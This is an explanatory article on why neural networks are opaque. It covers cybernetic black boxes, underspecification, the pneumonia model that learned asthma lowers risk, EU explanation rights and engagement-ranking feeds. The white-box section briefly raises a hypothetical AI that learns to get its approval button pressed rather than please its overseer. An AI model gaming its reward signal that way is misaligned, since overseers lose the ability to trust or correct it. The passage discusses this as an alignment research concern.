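# Black-box AI: the gap between what a model does and knowing why it does it

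## What makes a model a black box when every number in it can be read

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand. In artificial intelligence, the term usually refers to neural networks, which are used in chatbots, image classifiers and many systems that rank social media posts. Engineers choose a network's general structure and a large set of examples. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit the examples, so engineers do not write the rules the network follows. The trained network may work very well even though its makers may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer or what it will do with an unfamiliar input.

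The term "black box" is older than the technology and fits it a little awkwardly. The original black boxes were sealed, whereas the developer of a neural network can read and change every number in it. Yet people who build these systems still describe them as opaque. In the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, refers to something complex happening inside AI systems that "we can neither fully explain or predict".

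### The sealed box

The classic account comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, traced the problem to electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals. He can apply any voltage he likes to the inputs, observe what he can at the outputs, and must deduce what he can about the contents. Sometimes the problem was literal, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight developed a fault and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. Ashby, a psychiatrist by training, thought the same problem arose everywhere, including when a clinician tests the speech of a patient with brain damage or a child learns to work a door handle.

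The method he described is to settle on a set of inputs and outputs, act on the box, and write down what happens in order. In his worked example the box has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible output states, f, g, h and j. From a record of 17 successive moments the experimenter can fill in this table, where each cell gives the state that came next:

| | from f | from g | from h | from j |
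|---|---|---|---|---|
| input α | f | j | j | f |
| input β | h | no observation | h | f |

The table predicts the box's next state in seven of the eight situations. It doesn't help with the eighth, because the box was never in state g while the input was β, and no setting of the controls will now return it to g. Ashby concluded that all an experimenter can learn about any black box is what can be found by rearranging the record of its inputs and outputs.

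Even a full table of a machine's inputs and outputs would not determine what is inside it. Ashby cited the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had shown that any given behaviour can be produced by an indefinitely large number of different relay networks. Ashby's own example paired a heavy wheel, turned through a spring and slowed by liquid, with an electrical circuit made of an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. If an engineer matches the values correctly, the same sequence of inputs gives the same sequence of outputs in both, however many tests are run, so nobody could tell the machines apart with the middle of each covered.

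The philosopher Mario Bunge gave a mathematical theory of the black box in 1963, and acknowledged that it was superficial because it ignored what the box was made of. Ignoring the contents can be sensible. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, gives the example of a city's pollution. Anyone could trace each plume of smoke to its chimney, but the total fuel entering the city is enough to estimate the total carbon dioxide leaving it. People therefore treat systems as black boxes either because they cannot see inside or because they do not need to. Neural networks add a third case, in which people can see inside and want to know how the system works, but do not understand what they see.

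### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a long calculation. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo or a code for each word in a sentence. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple operation to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. It then passes everything to the next layer, which does the same. The weights determine the network's outputs, and training sets them using examples called training data.

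The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. Training then repeats one small correction a very large number of times. Take the smallest possible network, with a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input by *w*. Suppose that *w* is 3 and that a training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 10. The network outputs 6. A common measure of error is the squared difference, here (6 − 10)² = 16. Calculus gives the rate at which this error changes as *w* changes, which is −16, and the minus sign means that raising *w* will lower the error. The procedure therefore moves *w* a small step against that rate:

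new *w* = old *w* − (step size × rate of change of the error)

With a step size of 0.01, the weight becomes 3.16, the output 6.32 and the error about 13.5. More steps bring *w* close to 5, where the error is zero. Training a large network works the same way, except that one pass calculates how fast the error changes with each of billions of weights, and all the weights move at once.

For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the error is larger when the model gave less probability to the word that came next. Developers usually then train the model further. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, such as well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program gives each a score, called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers ultimately care about generalisation, meaning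 what the model does on inputs that were not in its training data, because a system that only reproduced its examples would be of little use.

No step in this procedure requires a weight to mean anything. If the toy network had a second weight, it would multiply its input first by *a* and then by *b*. With *a* at 2 and *b* at 3, the network would multiply by 6, but it would also do so with *a* at 6 and *b* at 1, or *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 12. Someone who reads in the file that *a* is 2 therefore learns almost nothing about what the network does. In a real network, each output depends on a great many weights together, and each weight affects a great many outputs. If anything inside an image classifier corresponds to "hoof", it will usually be a pattern spread over many numbers, and nothing in the file labels it.

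An online essay, *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, argues that models are black boxes relative to us because by default we have about as much insight into them as into an encrypted computation to which we lack the key. Unlike encryption, though, networks are not designed to be unreadable, and researchers have made some progress in understanding them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the belief that models are inscrutable as decades-old conventional wisdom that has since changed. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that the necessary information is not hidden, since researchers have complete access to the weights. Goodfire has a commercial reason for optimism, because its business is interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. Interpretability methods can now recover parts of some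 computations, such as how the language model Claude adds two numbers, but they do not yet make a whole large model readable to a person.

### Behaviour, mechanism and origin

"Why did it do that?" can mean several things. Suppose that a chatbot starts answering some English questions in French. The question may be about its behaviour, such as how often this happens, after which questions, and whether rewording them stops it. Anyone with access to the chatbot can investigate that in Ashby's way, by trying inputs and keeping a record. The question may also be about the mechanism, meaning the computation that produced the French. Studying it generally requires looking at or interfering with the numbers inside the model. Or the question may be about why training produced that computation. The cause might be a batch of mislabelled examples or a reward signal that happened to favour French. The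 evidence for that is in the training records, or in a second model trained without the suspect material.

In practice, a company can know some of these without knowing the others. It can document a behaviour thoroughly and have no idea of the mechanism. It can also trace the origin to a particular batch of data, delete the batch, see the French disappear, and still know nothing about how the model produced it.

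It is also possible to predict what a system will do without explaining why. An engineer can predict the movement of Ashby's wheel perfectly by building the circuit and reading off the answer, but this doesn't explain the movement, since the wheel contains no electricity. According to Bunge, working out an output from an input and the known properties of a system is normally a well-defined task, while working back from inputs and outputs to the kind of system that produced them usually has many solutions.

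It is just as common to be able to explain a system without being able to predict it. The programmers of a conventional chess engine wrote all its code and can explain any move step by step afterwards, but if they could predict its moves without running it, they would be as strong at chess as the engine is. Similarly, people understand how a roulette wheel works but can't predict the next colour. Ashby used the wheel to show that an observer can sometimes recover predictability by asking about something else, in this case the probability of red, which stays at about a half. Language models are somewhat similar, because they commonly choose each word partly at random from a list of likely ones. A tester may be unable to predict a chatbot's reply to a given question but still be able to predict that roughly one reply in fifty will contain an insult.

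A system can also appear random because the observer has left something out. Ashby described a pendulum recorded every quarter of a second. Released at 30°, it was at 10° a quarter-second later and at −24° a quarter-second after that. Released from rest at 10°, it was at 3° a quarter-second later. The same angle was followed by two different angles, so angle alone can't predict the pendulum's next position, but angle and speed together can. People who study deployed AI systems constantly face the same problem. Two users type the same question and get different answers, possibly because of an earlier conversation or a hidden instruction that neither of them can see.

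### Three kinds of opacity

Which of these questions someone can answer depends on who they are. In 2016, Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three sources of opacity. The distinction is still useful because the term "black box" lumps them together.

The simplest of Burrell's three sources of opacity is secrecy. A company or government knows how its system works but keeps the details private to protect a trade advantage or stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of technical skill. The code may be public, but most of the people it affects cannot read code. The third is the scale and character of machine learning. Even a specialist with full access cannot understand the system, because the procedure works on a very large number of inputs at once and need not divide the task as a person would. In one of her examples, a network that recognises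 handwritten digits, the inner layers did not break digits into the parts a person might describe, such as the two stacked loops of an 8.

Disclosure or an outside audit deals with opacity caused by secrecy, and education or a hired expert deals with opacity caused by lack of skill, but none of these does much about opacity caused by scale. When a company publishes source code, as X has done for its feed, outsiders learn how the parts of the system fit together. But whatever the system learned is in its weights, which the company's own engineers may understand little better than the public does.

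Much of the public argument about black boxes is rightly about secrecy, the kind of opacity that a law can end. Opacity that comes from a model's size is a stranger problem, and some researchers deny that it counts as opacity.

### The white-box argument

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used "white box" for a system built to a known structural plan. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, applied the term to neural networks in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She gave the name "the white box argument" to her case for optimism about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Later that year, she and Quintin Pope developed the argument in the essay *AI Is Easy to Control*.

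Belrose and Pope compared neural networks with brains. Nobody can read the strength of every connection in a human brain, let alone adjust them all, so parents, teachers and employers have to shape behaviour from outside, with rewards, punishments and words. The developer of a neural network can read and change all of its internals. If good output can be measured, the training procedure calculates how to change each weight to get more of it. They concluded that a network is in this sense a white box, and far easier to control than a person.

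In the best-known reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked readers to imagine a language model that reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt. He argued that a satisfying, intuitive explanation of why it outputs "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work, even though every number in the model is available. One commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought this too pessimistic. He guessed that a rigorous theory and toolkit for such questions could arrive in less than a decade, though he admitted that he had not thought about it much.

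Belrose replied in the same discussion that her argument holds across a very wide range of AI designs if developers use "some kind of white-box optimization" to align them. This clarifies the disagreement, because such optimisation does not require anyone to understand the result. For example, arithmetic alone moved the toy network's single weight from 3 towards 5. Belrose also said that developers can run many controlled experiments on a model, cut its reasoning short, or return it to an earlier state. Ashby observed that an animal that learns can never return to its untaught condition, so a psychologist has to start again with a new animal, but a developer with a saved copy of the weights can start again with the same model as often as necessary.

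Sam Marks, another researcher who responded under Byrnes's post, granted most of this. White-box access and control over the training environment and reward signal are advantages that nobody has with humans. He doubted whether they are enough, especially for systems much more capable than people.

Both sides are partly right, but they use "white" to mean different things. Being able to adjust a system is separate from being able to understand it, as a driver can steer a car without knowing how the engine works. The definition at the start depends on what the person judging the system understands, so a large neural network is still a black box, even to its developer. Belrose and Pope could accept that and reply that it matters less than people think, provided that developers can train the behaviour they want. The weak point in the white-box argument is that training adjusts weights to improve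 outputs on the examples and scores it has, so behaviour on other inputs depends on how the model generalises.

### Two hundred photos of cows and camels

A developer might train a network to tell cows from camels using 100 photos of cows, all standing on grass, and 100 photos of camels, all standing on sand. If the network then labelled all 200 photos correctly, the developer would naturally suppose that it had learned to recognise the animals.

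A network that correctly labels 200 out of 200 photos of cows and camels may have learned to recognize the animals. But if all the camels stand on sand and none of the cows do, a network that looked only at the ground would get the same score, so the developer cannot tell from the score which rule the network follows. The two rules disagree on a photo of a cow on a beach, which the ground rule would label "camel". This is an example of underspecification, in which several different rules fit the training data equally well, so the data do not determine which one the network learns.

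There are more than two such rules. If a photo can vary only in its animal and its ground, there are four possible kinds of photo, and the training data contain two of them. A rule may give either answer for each of the other two, which makes four rules with a perfect score:

| Rule | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal | cow | camel | cow | camel |
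| Go by the ground | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| "Camel" only for a camel on sand | cow | camel | cow | cow |
| "Cow" only for a cow on grass | cow | camel | camel | camel |

The last two columns are like the empty cell in Ashby's table. No observation fills them in.

Real photos differ in far more than two ways. Even ten yes-or-no features, such as a hump, a blue sky, a fence or a shadow to the left, have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. Two hundred photos can cover at most 200 of them, which leaves at least 824 combinations where a rule may answer either way. So at least 2⁸²⁴ rules, a number with 249 digits, fit all the photos.

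Training tends to produce some of these rules rather than others, and without such a tendency networks would not generalise at all. The tendency depends on the network's structure, the random numbers it started from, and the order of the examples, among other things. In this case it may well lead to a rule based on the ground, because a broad expanse of green is easier to detect than the outline of an animal seen from various angles. People can't see this tendency by looking through the photos. They see cows and camels, because they already sort the world by animals, so the data seem to contain one obvious lesson.

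The usual safeguard is to keep some photos out of training and test the network on them. If those photos came from the same source, their cows are on grass too, and every rule in the table passes again. A photo of a cow on sand, labelled "cow", would help, because it eliminates two of the four rules in the table. With real photos, a great many other rules would still fit, and the developer has to think of sand before looking for such a picture.

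The same gap exists in reinforcement learning, where the developer supplies scores instead of labels. Marks gave the example of an AI system that is rewarded during fine-tuning when a human overseer presses a thumbs-up button. Suppose that throughout training the overseer presses the button exactly when they are happy. Training might then produce a system that aims to make people happy or one that aims to get the button pressed, since both would receive identical rewards. Marks thought it "not obvious" which would result. The developer can read every weight and controls the reward, but even the complete training record would not show which aim the system had learned.

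## A hospital model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

In the 1990s, researchers studying pneumonia met a real problem related to the invented example of the cows and camels. Pneumonia affected more than 3 million people a year in the United States and led to over 900,000 hospital admissions in 1987. Many patients could recover at home with antibiotic tablets, which was cheaper and more comfortable and avoided the infections people catch in hospital. Researchers in the Cost-Effective HealthCare project, based at the University of Pittsburgh, wanted to help doctors decide which patients to admit. They trained models on past cases to estimate a patient's risk of death from information a doctor could get around the time of admission.

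### Two sets of patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight such models. The records covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% of the patients died. Clinical experts chose 46 features that might matter, including age, breathing rate, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and kept the other 4,352 for testing.

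One model used logistic regression, a standard method in medicine that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Another was a rule learner, which produces rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood, predict survival". There was also a neural network that took a day to train, though with about 600 weights it was tiny by today's standards. Even so, Cooper and colleagues called neural networks a black-box method and counted this as a weakness, because it is hard to inspect what a network has learned or to add medical knowledge that the training data lack.

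The worst mistake such a model could lead to is sending home a patient who then dies. The team therefore counted the deaths among the patients each model predicted would survive. When any of the eight models classed about 30% of patients as likely survivors, fewer than 1.5% of that group had died. Over the range the team examined, from 10% to 60% of patients, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

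A second study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), included people treated at home. It covered 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Canada. The researchers trained 11 models to predict a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for certain emergencies. They compared the models by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had a dire outcome than to a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

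| Model | AUC on 686 test patients |
|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.854 |
| Rule learner | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 |

Some of the best network's seemingly large lead over logistic regression may be an accident of how the team selected features. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients, but did worse when trained on the full 1,601. The network's lead over the rule learner was not statistically significant.

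Cooper and colleagues also estimated that if hospitals had followed the best network, they would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors actually sent home 280, and five of those had a dire outcome too. Across American emergency departments, the reduction in admissions would have saved nearly $1.5 billion a year at 1994 prices. The team called this analysis preliminary and thought proper experiments with such models might be worthwhile.

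### Why the most accurate model stayed out of the clinic

The project decided against using its neural networks on patients. Rich Caruana, who had worked on both studies, later explained the decision in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). According to the paper, the rule learner had found in one of the two sets of patients that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

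In the hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than pneumonia patients in general, even though asthma makes it harder to breathe. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there more than offset the added risk.

The story appeared in print about twenty years after the event. The asthma rule is not in the 1997 evaluation or in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), the paper that describes the rule learner in most detail. But when Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the 14,199 patients, it learned the same pattern, which is good evidence that the pattern was in the data.

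The danger comes from a difference between two probabilities:

- the probability that an asthmatic patient dies when treated as hospitals were then treating such patients;
- the probability that the same patient dies if sent home.

The records gave a good estimate of a patient's risk of death with the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without it. Effective treatment lowers the death rate in the records, which can make the treatment look unnecessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk matches the records, but a hospital that sends them home because of that estimate raises their risk to 25%.

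More records of the same kind would not have solved this. All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so the data contained no asthmatic patients sent home. Unlike the cow and camel photos, these records did favour one answer, but it was about the risk to asthmatic patients treated in hospital, and doctors needed to know the risk if those patients were sent home.

The researchers knew they were taking this kind of risk. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their approach had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and Ambrosino and colleagues listed the same assumption as a limitation. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have produced the ideal data, but it would have been unethical because some very sick people would have been sent home. The second study only partly avoided the problem, because doctors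 had admitted 132 of the 394 patients whom the network would have sent home, and the team had to assume that those 132 would have done just as well at home.

Once the researchers knew about the asthma rule, they could have repaired the network. Caruana and colleagues mention several methods, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They were sure that the network had learned the same pattern as the rule learner, although they report no test of this. They worried more that it had learned other patterns nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home.

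The project therefore went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight. On the larger set of patients, this choice lowered AUC by only about 0.02.

### A model with a graph for each feature

Logistic regression is easy to read partly because it is crude. If a model gives age a single weight, the ten years from 30 to 40 add as much to the risk score as the ten years from 80 to 90. The Pittsburgh researchers got around this by dividing age into ranges by hand. Caruana and colleagues instead used a generalised additive model, which learns a curve for each feature:

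log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₄₆(*x*₄₆)

Here *p* is the patient's probability of dying and *x*₁ to *x*₄₆ are the 46 features. Each *f* is a function, learned from the training data, that turns the value of one feature into points. The baseline, *b*, sets the average risk. The left-hand side is the log odds, a way of writing a probability so that contributions can be added. A total of 0 means a 50% risk, and a total of about −2.2 means 10%.

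The full version also has terms for pairs of features, because some features matter differently in combination. For example, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. The training procedure kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all. A doctor can view each single-feature term as a graph and each pair as a coloured map.

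The table below shows a worked example for an 86-year-old patient who has asthma and is breathing fast. The baseline and age score are close to those in the published model, but the breathing and asthma scores are invented.

| | As learned | Asthma removed | Asthma corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Fast breathing | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
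| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total | −1.65 | −1.25 | −0.85 |
| Risk of death | 16% | 22% | 30% |

The last row is calculated with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). A doctor who sees −0.40 next to asthma can ask where it came from, then delete or change it without changing the other terms. The neural network has no single number for asthma to correct. But the +0.40 in the last column has to come from the doctor's knowledge, because the right figure can't be learned from the records.

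The additive model with pairs was readable and still at least as accurate as the other models Caruana and colleagues tested on the same patients. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many decision trees. The comparison did not include a new neural network.

The graphs also showed things the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected the same cause as with asthma, since these patients may get more treatment and get it earlier. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because the database listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients. The hospitals' coding system used zero for both normal and missing values.

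A graph shows how a feature changes the prediction, but not why the feature is associated with survival. Making sense of the asthma term required knowing about intensive care. Removing a feature and retraining the model can shift the feature's effect to correlated features. Wheezing was one of the 46 features, so a model trained without the asthma feature might have learned part of the same pattern from wheezing.

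Size is a problem too. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with 3,956 features and over 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They explained its predictions by listing the terms that mattered most for a particular patient. This is useful to a doctor treating that patient, but nobody is likely to check 4,000 graphs, so a bad rule about a rare condition could easily go unnoticed.

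### Must doctors be able to read the model?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, and that explaining a black box afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm. In a 2021 talk with the same title, Rudin gave the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a mistake in his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending.

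The pneumonia study is good evidence for her view. A readable model revealed the problem, and readable models were about as accurate as the network. These models had also learned the asthma rule, but their readability allowed someone to notice it. People notice what surprises them. The researchers caught the asthma rule but missed the similar patterns for lung disease and chest pain, even with readable models. A false rule that sounded medically reasonable would have been even harder to catch.

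The philosopher Alex London takes the other side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody knows, and accepts them because careful tests show that they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists learned how it relieves pain. London also describes a demanding standard for full explanation from older work on medical computer systems, where justifying a recommendation meant showing how it followed from medical causes and principles. The additive model fails that standard because it shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk but contains nothing about intensive care.

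Whether London is right about a case like this depends on what counts as a careful test. Measuring accuracy on held-out patients would not have caught the asthma rule, because the 4,352 test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and those with asthma had received the same intensive care. With the invented figures used earlier, the dangerous model that gave them a 5% risk would match the test records, while a corrected model that gave them the 25% risk they would face at home would appear to be wrong.

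London's argument requires a test of what happens when doctors use the model, just as a drug trial tests what happens when patients take the drug. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial that would give randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such trials are feasible. Cooper and colleagues cited a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a model's predictions of death reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

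A trial could still miss the asthma rule. If one patient in twenty had asthma, a trial of that size would include only about 87 asthmatic patients, split between the two groups. Doctors who knew that asthma was dangerous might also ignore the model and admit them anyway. The trial would then find no harm, and the rule would remain in the model, where it could harm patients at a hospital that trusted the model more. If the doctors did follow the model, the trial would reveal the rule only through patients' deaths. Reading the model first could reveal it without those deaths, which is a reason to do so even for someone who agrees with London that the trial should settle whether to use the model.

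Another philosopher, Maya Krishnan, doubts that interpretability is the right thing to demand. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argued that the idea is unclear and that people usually want it for other ends, such as preventing discrimination or checking that a decision is justified, which they can often achieve without it.

The pneumonia case partly supports her. The researchers could have looked for the asthma rule without understanding any of the network's weights. They could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record, run the network again and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They could have tested all 46 features this way in an afternoon, and a doctor could have looked through the results for anything odd. They could also have counted deaths among patients with and without asthma, without using a model, then asked the hospitals about the difference.

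These checks work because the inputs are few and have names. A doctor knows what "asthma" means and has an opinion about how it should affect the risk. The inputs to an image classifier are pixels, and a doctor learns nothing from changing one pixel from dark to light. For a language model, there is no complete list of the things in a text that might affect the answer. Testing a model from outside therefore depends on someone thinking of the right question. The pneumonia researchers rejected the network because they feared the questions they had not thought of.

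### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law now gives people some right to an explanation of decisions that computers make about them. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on one such case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated credit check found that she could not be relied on to pay, even though the contract would have cost only €10 a month.

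The Court held that the company responsible must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data about them would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

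The kind of explanation the Court suggested would work well for the pneumonia model. If a patient learned that the hospital would have admitted her had she not had asthma, she would know at once that something was wrong. The hospital could produce this explanation for a neural network by changing one input and running the network again, so the ruling does not require a readable model. However, the right to an explanation mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so it might not apply when a doctor uses the model as one piece of advice among several.

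Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A model that advises on hospital admission might well count.

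The Act's original timetable set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the first of those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, patients will probably get little use from it before then.

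## Social media feeds that learned to promote racist posts

The Pittsburgh researchers kept their neural network away from patients because they feared what else it had learned. Social media companies use much larger networks, called ranking models, to choose what billions of people see, and nobody can check everything those networks have learned either. A ranking model orders the posts in a feed by predicting how a user will react to each one. Engagement usually means the reactions a platform can measure, such as likes, replies, reposts and viewing time. Amplification is the extra exposure a post gets from a ranked feed compared with a chronological one.

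Researchers inside and outside the companies have found that such feeds can favour posts that make people angry, as racist posts often do. A company could build a feed like this without anyone there wanting to promote racism, though someone might still have foreseen the result. Leaked documents show some of what Facebook knew and when.

### How a feed gets its order

Twitter published much of the code for its "For You" feed in March 2023, a few months before it became X. Twitter said the feed reduces roughly 500 million posts a day to the handful that a user sees. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that most major platforms use the same kind of design. Twitter's design is therefore a reasonable guide to how the others work.

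When a user opens the app, the system collects about 1,500 candidate posts. According to Li and Gao (2026), who rebuilt the 2023 system to study it in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, about half come from accounts the user follows and the rest from elsewhere on the platform, and a small, fast model then filters them. A large neural network uses several thousand features of each remaining post, its author, the user and their past behaviour to calculate the probability that the user will like the post, repost it, reply to it, report it or take other actions.

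The network learned to do this from records of users' past behavior. Each time the feed showed someone a post, whether they replied became one training example for predicting replies.

These probabilities alone do not put the posts in order, because one post may be likely to get a like and another a reply. The system therefore multiplies each probability by a number that reflects how much the company values that reaction, then adds up the results:

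score = Σ (formula weight × probability of the reaction)

Σ means "add these up for every kind of reaction". Engineers also call these multipliers weights, but people choose them, unlike the weights inside the network, which training sets. The system then sorts the posts by score, highest first. Separate filters remove posts that break the platform's rules.

Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical explainer on X's feed and the racist riots of 2024, reproduces the formula weights that Twitter published in 2023. These are the main ones:

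| Predicted reaction | Formula weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 |
| Visit to the author's profile, followed by a like or reply | 12 |
| "Show less", block or mute | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

Accounts of these numbers differ. Social Media Today relayed a list with likes at 30, reposts at 20 and replies at 1, apparently from another part of the code. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, valued a reply at 27 reposts, and Amnesty valued it at 26 likes. Under the published weights, a reply is worth 27 likes or 13.5 reposts. Li and Gao give the same weights as Amnesty for likes, reposts and replies, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the same weight for reports.

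### How a provocation can beat a popular post

Suppose the system has to rank two posts for one user, a photo of a dog and a racist provocation. The probabilities in this example are invented, but the formula weights are Twitter's.

| | Formula weight | Dog photo: probability | Dog photo: points | Provocation: probability | Provocation: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
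| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.02 | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.0675 | 0.04 | 0.5400 |
| Report | −369 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | −0.1845 |
| **Score** | | | **0.1275** | | **0.3955** |

The user is more than twice as likely to like the dog post, but the provocative post scores about three times as high and appears above it in the feed. Almost all of the provocative post's points come from the 4% chance that the user will reply. The formula gives a reply the same number of points whether it agrees with the post or calls it disgusting.

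A higher predicted chance of being reported lowers a post's score. If that chance rises from one in 2,000 to about one in 800 for the offensive post, the two posts tie. Above that, the dog post ranks higher. The formula therefore rewarded posts that people were likely to argue with and unlikely to report, rather than offensive posts in general.

The system makes its predictions separately for each user, so the penalty is smallest for the people least likely to report a racist post, and they are the most likely to see it. If a user has a 0.002 probability of reporting the provocation and the other figures stay the same, its score for that user is −0.158 and it moves down the feed. For a user with a 0.0001 probability of reporting it, the score is 0.543.

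The result also depends heavily on the weight given to a reply, which an employee can change in a moment. According to Li and Gao, X cut that weight from 13.5 to 5 in the weights it published in August 2026. If X had changed nothing else, the dog post would score 0.085 and the provocation 0.0555, so their order would reverse.

This calculation doesn't have to represent race or hatred. The network could predict a 4% chance of a reply because the author's last fifty posts all started arguments and this user often joins in. Ruofan Ding, a machine-learning engineer who worked on TikTok's recommendation system from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that engineers like him paid little attention to what posts contained. "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number," he said.

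The network may still have learned something about race. If certain groups of users reply to racist posts, a pattern inside the network that distinguishes those posts from others would improve its predictions, and training could produce one without anyone noticing. But the feed would promote racist posts with or without such a pattern, so a company could not rule out the problem by confirming that its code never mentions race.

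Like the pneumonia model, a ranking model can accurately predict the wrong thing. It may correctly predict that a user will reply to a post, but what matters is whether the user is glad to have seen it. Training the network on more records of replies would not correct this, because it would make the network better at finding provocations that people can't resist answering.

The feed also changes the data it learns from. A post near the top gets more viewers and so more replies, which the system uses for later predictions. People who post notice what does well and write more of it. Narayanan thought outsiders would have to understand this feedback loop to know what a feed does. He also pointed out that Twitter had withheld the trained models and the data behind them to protect users' privacy, so nobody outside could use the release to find out why a particular post had reached a particular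 person.

### What Facebook hoped for and what it found

Companies expected people to like ranked feeds. In 2019, Twitter's engineers wrote on the blog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, that users were more satisfied and had more conversations when they saw the best posts first. However, the ranking formula counts both a conversation between friends about a dog and an argument about immigrants as replies.

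Facebook had made a larger push for conversation in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. According to documents the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, staff also hoped to reverse a decline in commenting and posting. The internal points system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment.

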